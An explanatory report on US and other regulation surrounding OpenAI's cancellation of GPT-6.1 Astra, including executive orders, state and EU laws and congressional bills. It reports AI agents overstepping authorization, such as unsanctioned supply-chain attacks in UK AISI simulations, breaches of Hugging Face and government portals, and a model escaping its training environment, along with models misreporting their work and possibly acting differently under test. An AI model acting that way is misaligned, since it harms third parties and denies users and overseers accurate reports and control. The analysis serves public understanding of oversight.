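# US politics and regulation around OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

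## What did OpenAI cancel, and what else happened that week?

GPT-6.1 Astra is an artificial intelligence model that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, planned to release in October 2026 and then withheld. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on Monday, September 28, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, saying the model had fallen short of the company's safety standards. According to OpenAI, the model misreported its own work and went beyond what its users had allowed.

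On Tuesday, September 29, President Trump signed an executive order on what federal agencies call AI, and leaders of AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. On Wednesday the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and others. Some commentators saw a contradiction in the government promoting superintelligence (in technical use, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work) while a leading company kept its newest model off the market. Whether they were right depends partly on what OpenAI held back and why, and OpenAI has made little of that public.

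### The model and its predecessor

Astra is OpenAI's flagship line of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The first, GPT-6 Astra, came out on September 3. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and said people might one day date the arrival of artificial general intelligence to its release. Artificial general intelligence usually means an AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

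According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability, and businesses got it first so that they could repair weaknesses in their systems. Fortune (2026) had reported two days earlier that only a handful of partners would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Two sister models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, followed in the week before the cancellation.

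GPT-6.1 Astra was due within two months of its predecessor. It was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) described the expected improvement over GPT-6 Astra as major, above all in handling tasks without human help.

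That makes 6.1 a model for use as an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code terminal. Someone who gives an agent an afternoon's work sets limits at the start and reads a report at the end, without watching each step. If the agent ignores the limits or the report is false, the user may have no other way to find out. OpenAI said 6.1 had slipped both in staying within limits and in reporting accurately.

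### The reasons OpenAI gave

The stated reasons come from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. In the statement that Stanciuc quotes, Jain said the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". She named a second shortfall in how the model "communicates back to the user" about the work it has done. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, attributes to her the comparison that matters most: the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one for each fault. Both are alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its users and developers intend. (A test of capability checks whether it can do the work at all.)

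A house-sitter makes the terms easier to hold on to. The owner asks him to water the plants.

- If he waters half of them and stops, he is lazy in Jain's sense.
- If he waters none and leaves a note saying that he did them all, that is deception. For an AI agent the equivalent is a report that all the checks on a program passed when the agent skipped some of them.
- If he finds the watering can locked in the shed and breaks the lock without phoning the owner, he has failed on scope authorization, OpenAI's term for whether a model keeps to what it was permitted to do and asks before going further.

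A model that gives up at the first obstacle won't do anything unauthorized to get past it, so a model can become less lazy and more likely to overstep at the same time. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by NPR, describes much the same problem. It reports that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. The two changes may therefore have had a common cause, though OpenAI did not say so.

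The *Journal* reported that 6.1 was more deceptive than the previous version. In Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Jain explained that the model showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception. Jain's quoted words are milder and concern how the model describes its work. An evaluation of this kind can establish that a model's account of its work doesn't match what it did. It is much harder to determine whether the mismatch reflects anything like an intention to mislead, and headlines saying that the model "lied" skip that question.

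Jain gave no figures. Neither the Associated Press nor Stanciuc reports a score for either evaluation, the number of trials, or the level at which OpenAI would have approved the release. "Worse than GPT-6 Astra" could therefore mean slightly worse or much worse.

GPT-6 Astra was a high standard for comparison by OpenAI's own account. In its safety overview for that model, OpenAI called it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous frontier model, and better at staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI's September statements don't rule out that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra but better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

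### The British figure of 29.2% belongs to another model

On the day the cancellation became public, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published results for GPT-6 Astra, the model already on the market. The most striking number appeared the next day in a news headline, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). That figure, which applies to GPT-6 Astra and not to the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) and the accompanying 32-page technical report.

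AISI ran the tests before GPT-6 Astra's public release. It asked the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and checked whether it would go after targets outside that task. Other language models simulated the entire setting, so nothing real was at risk. AISI also turned off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

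GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which was run on a smaller set of tests, never did.

Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when AISI told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. AISI tested this on the ten scenarios most likely to set off the behavior. The model also often asked for permission first, but the only answer it could get was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Constantin reports that the model sometimes took this as a yes, even after noting that no human had written it.

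These results do not show how often GPT-6 Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use, because the filters were off, the task was a cybersecurity exercise, and AISI warned that the model may have recognized the simulation and behaved differently as a result. They complicate OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra keeps to its scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, since AISI measured the reverse on this kind of task. Both can be true, because OpenAI's suite and AISI's simulations test different situations. Still, it is a little uncomfortable that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to match GPT-6 Astra on scope when AISI, a government tester, had just reported that GPT-6 Astra overstepped more often than its predecessors.

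### The summer's incidents

By September OpenAI also had real incidents to worry about. In June one of its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and in July its agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Stanciuc describes the systems involved as test models. OpenAI later disclosed more cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization, according to the Associated Press.

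Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (August 10, 2026) lists comparable behavior in internal testing at Anthropic and Meta. It also lists 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI documented during its own cybersecurity tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The public learned of most of these events from the organizations running the agents. As background to its September tests, AISI cites its own incident report, Anthropic's, and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach; for Meta, it cites a press report. The list therefore contains what the developers noticed and, for the most part, chose to publish. It is a poor basis for ranking companies, because a company that looks harder for incidents and discloses more of them will appear worse.

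The incidents worried people in the industry. On September 11 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked at a staff meeting about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) covers that report along with warnings from former researchers and employee resignations. It also says that demand for Astra had strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that the company stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Later that month Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were among the industry leaders who publicly called for slower development.

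### The training pause

OpenAI had already stopped training its most advanced models when the *Journal* published its story. It had said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI later wrote in a November 18 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that the pause ran from September 20 to October 1 and covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models.

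Accounts differ on why OpenAI paused training. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* and the Associated Press tie the pause to the government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* cites OpenAI's incident report, which links the pause to a separate event on September 20, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. The second account is better supported because it rests on OpenAI's own report and matches the reason OpenAI gave in November, that a research model had gained limited internet access. Reporters probably connected the pause to the government sites because those disclosures came at about the same time.

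KQED counted this as OpenAI's second pause in three months. In the first, which it announced on August 18, OpenAI suspended some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*.

The pause and the cancellation were separate decisions. OpenAI paused because it doubted it could contain its strongest models during training. It cancelled 6.1, which already had a release month, because of how the model behaved in tests. Jain's quoted reasons for the cancellation do not include the September 20 event.

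The pause left lasting changes. According to a summary of the November post by the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, monitoring automatically stops a job if a model reaches the network, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI also introduced a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

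### Cancelled or delayed?

News outlets differed on whether OpenAI had canceled or delayed the model. The *Journal*, Stanciuc and Gangwar wrote of a cancellation. The Associated Press wrote that OpenAI was "delaying" the model, and Euronews described a postponement in *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026). The French agency AFP reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model, in a story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Ray reported the confirmation in the same terms.

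"Cancelled" is the accurate word for GPT-6.1 Astra. A delay implies that the same model will come out later, but the *Journal* reported that OpenAI planned instead to focus on making its next models safer. Its next flagship, released in mid-November, was indeed a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra. "Delayed" is partly true for customers, who waited until November for a better Astra than the one they had. People may also use the word because OpenAI had delayed an earlier Astra model that summer, before releasing it on September 3.

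The Associated Press reported that Altman was scheduled to give the keynote at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, in San Francisco on Tuesday, September 29. The White House event, which OpenAI expected Brockman to attend, was the same day. DevDay's date has caused some confusion because AFP placed the news one day before the conference, counting from Monday's confirmation, but *Deccan Chronicle* printed the AFP story on Tuesday, which made the conference appear to be on Wednesday.

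OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the cancellation, together with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. On November 17, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked 6.2 Astra second among all models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. That ranking measures capability, not the faults Jain had named. By releasing 6.2, OpenAI implied that it was satisfied on deception and scope authorization. The release alone does not show whether the company had reversed the two regressions or had only brought them back within its limits. Scores for GPT-6 Astra, 6.1 and 6.2 on the same two evaluations would settle that. It is also unclear from the version number whether 6.2 is a repaired 6.1 or the product of a new training run.

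### Timeline, September 3 to mid-November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, to businesses first |
| September 11 | Bloomberg reports that Altman has discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories |
| September 20 | A research model gains limited internet access; OpenAI's training pause begins |
| Week of September 21 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
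| September 28 | *The Wall Street Journal* reports the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirms it |
| September 28 | AISI publishes its tests of GPT-6 Astra |
| September 29 | OpenAI holds DevDay in San Francisco |
| September 29 | President Trump signs the order "Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence" |
| September 29 | Leaders of AI companies sign voluntary commitments at the White House |
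| September 30 | The Federal Trade Commission confirms its investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
| October 1 | OpenAI's training pause ends |
| Mid-November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| November 18 | OpenAI publishes *Managing frontier AI risk* |

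## Could the government have blocked the model, or required its release?

The decision belonged to OpenAI. In September 2026, no federal or state law required developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, and no official had clear power to force a company to release one. The Commerce Department could, however, obstruct a release by sending the company a letter under export-control law, like the one it sent Anthropic in June. Lawyers disagree about whether that letter was lawful.

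### The first orders and the AI Action Plan

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It affects a private company only if Congress has already given an agency some power over that company, so no order could by itself have made OpenAI ask permission.

In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office. Three days later, on January 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). He told agencies to review all their actions under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new aim of American dominance in AI. The new order put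 no duties on developers. By September 2026, the government had been without the federal rule most likely to have given it GPT-6.1's test results for twenty months.

Order 14179 also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan recommends more than 90 policies, most about loosening rules, building data centers and selling American AI abroad. It also recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, work with developers to examine frontier models for national security risks. Developers could decline, but earlier in 2026 the department announced that some frontier laboratories had agreed to let CAISI test models before deployment (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026).

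In December 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025), which created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the state laws it found onerous, including any that might force developers to disclose information in breach of the Constitution. States with laws on the list could lose part of their federal broadband money. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, and his advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws.

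The order threatened the American law that mattered most for GPT-6.1, a California statute that was about to start requiring disclosures from OpenAI. But a president cannot override a state statute without a court ruling or an act of Congress, and Congress had passed no such act by September 2026.

### Order 14409, section by section

Trump nearly abandoned the order that bears most directly on OpenAI's situation. He was due to sign it on May 21, 2026, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying in. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry worried a voluntary review of new models would become a licensing system.

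Trump signed the executive order on June 2. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as nearly identical to a draft that leaked in May. But the period of government access shrank. Frazier and Rozenshtein had discussed a 90-day window, and the signed order allows up to 30 days.

The order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has five sections:

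- Section 1 sets out the purpose, which is to promote AI and strengthen security by working with private companies, without "overly burdensome regulation".
- Section 2 concerns defenses against hacking. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their own systems and to form a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which officials and companies coordinate the search for software flaws.
- Section 3 concerns government access to new models.
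- Section 4 tells prosecutors to give priority to crimes that people commit by using AI against computers.
- Section 5 is standard legal language. It leaves agencies' existing powers intact and gives nobody a right to sue over the order.

Under Section 3, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of models' capability in cyber operations to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), the section cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A critical heise online article, *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, pointed out that the president had no means of enforcing such access and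 described the companies as "voluntold".

The working details are in a framework that the White House finished by its early-August deadline and declined to publish, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with companies on August 4. Those present, OpenAI among them, agreed to the arrangement, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). People familiar with the meetings gave some of the contents to Axios for *Scoop* (2026):

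- The framework covers only closed models, whose developers don't let others download them.
- The models must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but neither term has a clear definition.
- Officials from several agencies share the review, and the developer or agency must log who uses the model.
- Officials asked for models as close as possible to the version the public would get.

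GPT-6.1 Astra fits this description fairly well. It was a closed model with a planned release month, and its predecessor had crossed OpenAI's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. If OpenAI followed the framework and still meant to launch in October, agencies would have had access by about September. But their benchmark measures how well a model can attack computers. GPT-6.1 fell short on reporting its work honestly and staying within its permissions, and a model could do badly on both without being any better at hacking. Under the framework, an official who noticed the problem could only have asked OpenAI to wait.

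Section 4 addresses the behavior more directly. It requires the attorney general to prioritize three existing laws, on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, when someone uses AI to enter or damage a computer without authorization. The section expressly includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose. It applies whether or not the model is on the market, since an agent can also break into a computer during testing.

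It creates no new crime, however. The main computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires knowing or intentional access. Someone who sends an agent to break into a hospital's records meets that condition. A developer whose agent enters a government portal during a test may not, because nobody at the company meant it to go there. Most of the summer's incidents at OpenAI were of the second type, as was the risk that GPT-6.1 posed. An agent that exceeds its instructions without anyone intending it to is also a poor fit for Section 4's heading, "Protection Against Criminal Actors".

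### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two AI models it had just released. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department partly reversed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiation, S&P Global (2026) reported.

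The letter and the order are compatible as written. Section 3(c) limits only what Section 3 authorizes and does not affect other laws, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce relied on export-control law, which lets it privately inform a company that a particular export needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department sends these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A directive covering every foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States, had no precedent.

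The legal dispute is over whether answering someone's prompt counts as an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, gives the argument against the Commerce Department. The regulations treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person as an export, even inside the United States. But the department explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A person chatting with Fable sees its answers but never its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. If that is not a release, the department had no authority over foreign users inside the country.

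Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay counters that the deemed-export rules exclude compiled software even though a determined engineer can work backward from it to the source code, so the possibility of extraction has not been enough to trigger those rules before. The essay also calls it odd that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries and then applied it to all foreigners.

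Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out a reading more favorable to the government, in which Congress gave Commerce very broad authority and the department used it quickly to keep a sensitive capability from spreading before anyone came to harm. This reading fairly explains why export controls exist, but it does less to answer the narrower textual question of what Anthropic exported. A lawsuit filed on June 23 raised that question in federal court.

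If OpenAI had wanted to release GPT-6.1 in October, Commerce could have sent it a letter like the one Anthropic received. Anthropic complied at once, and OpenAI would have had the same trouble telling its users apart. Commerce would have needed a national security reason, and a model that gives its customers false progress reports is not an obvious one. Still, a letter could have kept GPT-6.1 off the market for a while, even if it was unlawful, and the first few weeks may matter more than the eventual ruling to a company about to launch a product.

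A request might have been enough to block the model, because companies had reason to fear what would follow if they refused. Bailey writes in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026) that OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 series in June because the government asked it to, and criticizes officials for never publishing what triggered the restrictions or why they ended. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary review in the June order, S&P Global reported.

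Forcing a release would have been harder. The Defense Production Act lets the president put the government's national defense orders ahead of a company's other customers, and an administration might try to use it to obtain a model for federal agencies. But nothing in the act plainly allows the president to make a company offer a product to the public. Order 14179 calls for AI dominance and the Action Plan promotes innovation, but neither adds that power.

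### The duties that OpenAI did have

The laws on frontier models that several governments had passed by September 2026 mostly concern paperwork. According to the CSIS analysis *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI once publicly advocated licensing for powerful models. Licensing then lost political support, and lawmakers converged on the milder requirement that developers write and publish safety frameworks. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the bills that became California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both centered on published safety protocols.

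SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest rules are for companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which includes OpenAI. Such a company must:

- publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model before or when it deploys the model;
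- send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models;
- report critical safety incidents to that office, normally within 15 days.

Under SB 53, the duty to publish a model report begins when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to outsiders for use. OpenAI never did that with GPT-6.1, so it didn't have to publish a report. The other three duties don't depend on a release, but they are narrow because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that claims to have run checks it skipped falls far below that threshold.

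Based on what OpenAI's Saachi Jain disclosed, the company probably had no critical safety incident to report about GPT-6.1. The state laws count certain cases of a model using deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring as critical safety incidents, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft left this out. But California's version excludes behavior in an evaluation built to provoke it and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. Jain described test results in which the model misinformed its user, rather than its developer.

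SB 53 gives California no power to forbid a release, but it could matter indirectly. The law requires a company to follow its published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If OpenAI's framework barred the release of a model with such scores, launching GPT-6.1 anyway would have been a violation. In the quoted remarks, Jain refers to a "bar" but doesn't connect it to that framework, and a framework for catastrophic risk need not include every quality standard a company sets for its products.

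New York and Illinois followed California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments delayed its start until January 1, 2027. It will require frameworks much like California's and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's law has similar requirements and adds independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the law's starting date, with audits beginning a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three statutes a de facto national standard. Companies were preparing for all three, but in September 2026 only California's bound OpenAI.

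The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which no American state can do under its frontier law. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, eight weeks before the cancellation. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

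Most of the EU AI Act's obligations for a model begin when a company places it on the European market, and the act exempts research, testing and development before that point. OpenAI never placed GPT-6.1 on that market, but a few duties start earlier. For example, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the act's computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's guidelines also treat later versions from the same initial training run as one continuing model. If GPT-6.1 was such a version of a model that OpenAI already sold in Europe, some of the older model's obligations would have covered GPT-6.1's development too, but OpenAI would still have been free not to release it.

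### Three bills in Congress

Congress was considering many AI bills in September but had enacted none of them. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Adam Schiff had just written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were a promising idea, but that making every company accept them would take legislation.

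The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three current proposals. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft's wording could preempt the three state laws on frontier developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23, seven weeks after the draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The July version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. It would also have preempted new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

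Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare that revision with two newer proposals:

- Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would create a licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

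All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, a clear change from the summer. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing by December. The administration's June order, however, had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

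None of the three was law on December 4. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the new one. A federal law also might not add to the government's powers. When a draft bill from Anthropic leaked in October, Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the bill would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

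### GPT-6.1's results under each bill

Suppose a developer has a model with GPT-6.1's record: worse than its predecessor on one test of honest reporting and one of scope authorization. Suppose also that, unlike OpenAI, the developer wants to release it in October anyway. (If it would rather cancel, none of the three bills would stand in its way.) The proposals would treat it like this:

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
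|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer files | A risk framework, a model card and incident reports, if the revision keeps the July list | A request for approval | A safety framework and incident reports |
| Who examines the model | An independent verification organization | An independent verification organization | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What the model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standard | The regulator's conditions for approval | Safety standards set by the government |
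| Who can stop the release | The government, if it finds the model dangerous | The regulator, by withholding approval | The commerce secretary |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the two bad results would first raise the question of disclosure. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the July bill's requirements as model cards, which describe a model and its test results, along with risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. An auditor could check whether the developer had reported the regressions and followed its own framework. With no binding federal standard, the model would not fail automatically, so to block it, officials would have to decide that it was dangerous enough while its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, remained on sale. Their decision is hard to predict without the actual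 scores, but a release with the results disclosed seems more likely.

The MONITOR Act uses a licensing system, so officials can block a model by withholding approval until the developer satisfies them, whereas under the FRONTIER Act they must take action to stop it. A regulator shown two regressions in a model that works for hours unattended would have good reason to ask for more tests, and the October date would probably slip. But if the license conditions cover only catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons or large cyberattacks, a model that misreports its work could still pass.

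Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would test the model earliest, before the company's own staff could use it and before any public release. That would matter for agents, which can do damage while still in-house. If the government's standards included scope authorization, GPT-6.1's result could be a reason to refuse it, and the commerce secretary could block the release. The draft would also let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast a company's models gain capability.

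Most of those provisions would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law. Until then, the government would have little beyond an emergency power to halt a model. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jain described a model that "didn't quite meet the bar", which doesn't sound like that kind of danger. If Congress had passed the SAFE AI Act in the summer of 2026, the October decision would most likely still have been OpenAI's.

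The liability rules in the draft SAFE AI Act might have influenced that decision more than the power to block. They would make a developer liable when its model takes unintended actions against third parties. In the earlier example of an agent that breaks a shed's lock because nobody told it not to, the shed's owner could seek compensation from the developer. OpenAI's agents had already breached Hugging Face in July. A company facing that liability would have a financial reason to hold back a model that takes such actions, even if every regulator had cleared it.

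Any of the three regulators would also have to decide what counts as passing a test for scope authorization. This is hard because the same model could pass or fail depending on how clearly the examiner wrote the instructions. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked far less often when its instructions stated the limits more plainly. A legal standard would therefore need to specify the instructions, the tools and the number of runs as well as the passing score.

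## What did the "Super Intelligence" order change?

While Congress was debating who should be able to block a model, President Trump signed an order changing the federal government's term for artificial intelligence. Since September 29, 2026, federal agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. It did not affect what OpenAI or any other company could build, test or release.

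The "Super Intelligence" order is number 14434, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) and Mills's *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The number fits the sequence, since a later order, *Emergency Tax Relief on Diesel Fuel* (Federal Register, 2026), is 14435.

### What agencies have to do

The title, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), would suit a program to build something. The provisions are mostly about paperwork. In the summary by Wiley's lawyers, they come to this:

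- Agencies must use the new term in official letters, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other materials that aren't statutes.
- They must do so to the "maximum extent permitted by law".
- The new term covers everything that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence.
- Existing statutes, regulations, presidential actions, contracts and grants keep their old wording unless Congress or the executive branch later changes it.
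- Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, must propose a statutory definition of SI and recommend how to apply it across the executive branch.

Suppose an agency bought a chatbot in 2025 and writes a staff guide to it in November 2026. The agency must call the chatbot SI in the guide, but the 2025 contract still uses the term AI. If the guide quotes a federal law on AI, the quotation must keep the wording that Congress passed.

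Mills quotes a harsher-sounding line from the order, which says the executive branch will "no longer acknowledge" the old terms where the rule applies. Officials still have to carry out laws that contain the words "artificial intelligence", so they can't ignore them altogether. Mills takes the line to mean press releases, agency websites, new policy documents and official correspondence, which the main instruction already covers. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) treats the order's limit to what the law permits as an apparent admission that it may not reach very far.

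The borrowed definition is in section 9401(3) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, in a chapter on federal AI research called *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. Under it, AI is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

The definition doesn't require any particular level of ability. An ordinary spam filter qualifies because people give it the objective of catching junk mail, and it predicts which messages are junk and moves them out of the inbox.

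Trump had already used the same definition for "artificial intelligence" in Order 14179, which he signed in January 2025. Twenty months later, he gave the same technologies a new name.

Earlier presidential actions are exempt, so the June order on frontier models is also unchanged, and its review of new models is still voluntary.

### Nothing on building, funding, testing or releasing models

Wiley's list of key directives includes none of these. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the order as setting the government's preferred term, and *Trump Renames AI 'Super Intelligence' in New Executive Order* (Williams, 2026) calls it primarily a change of terminology and communications.

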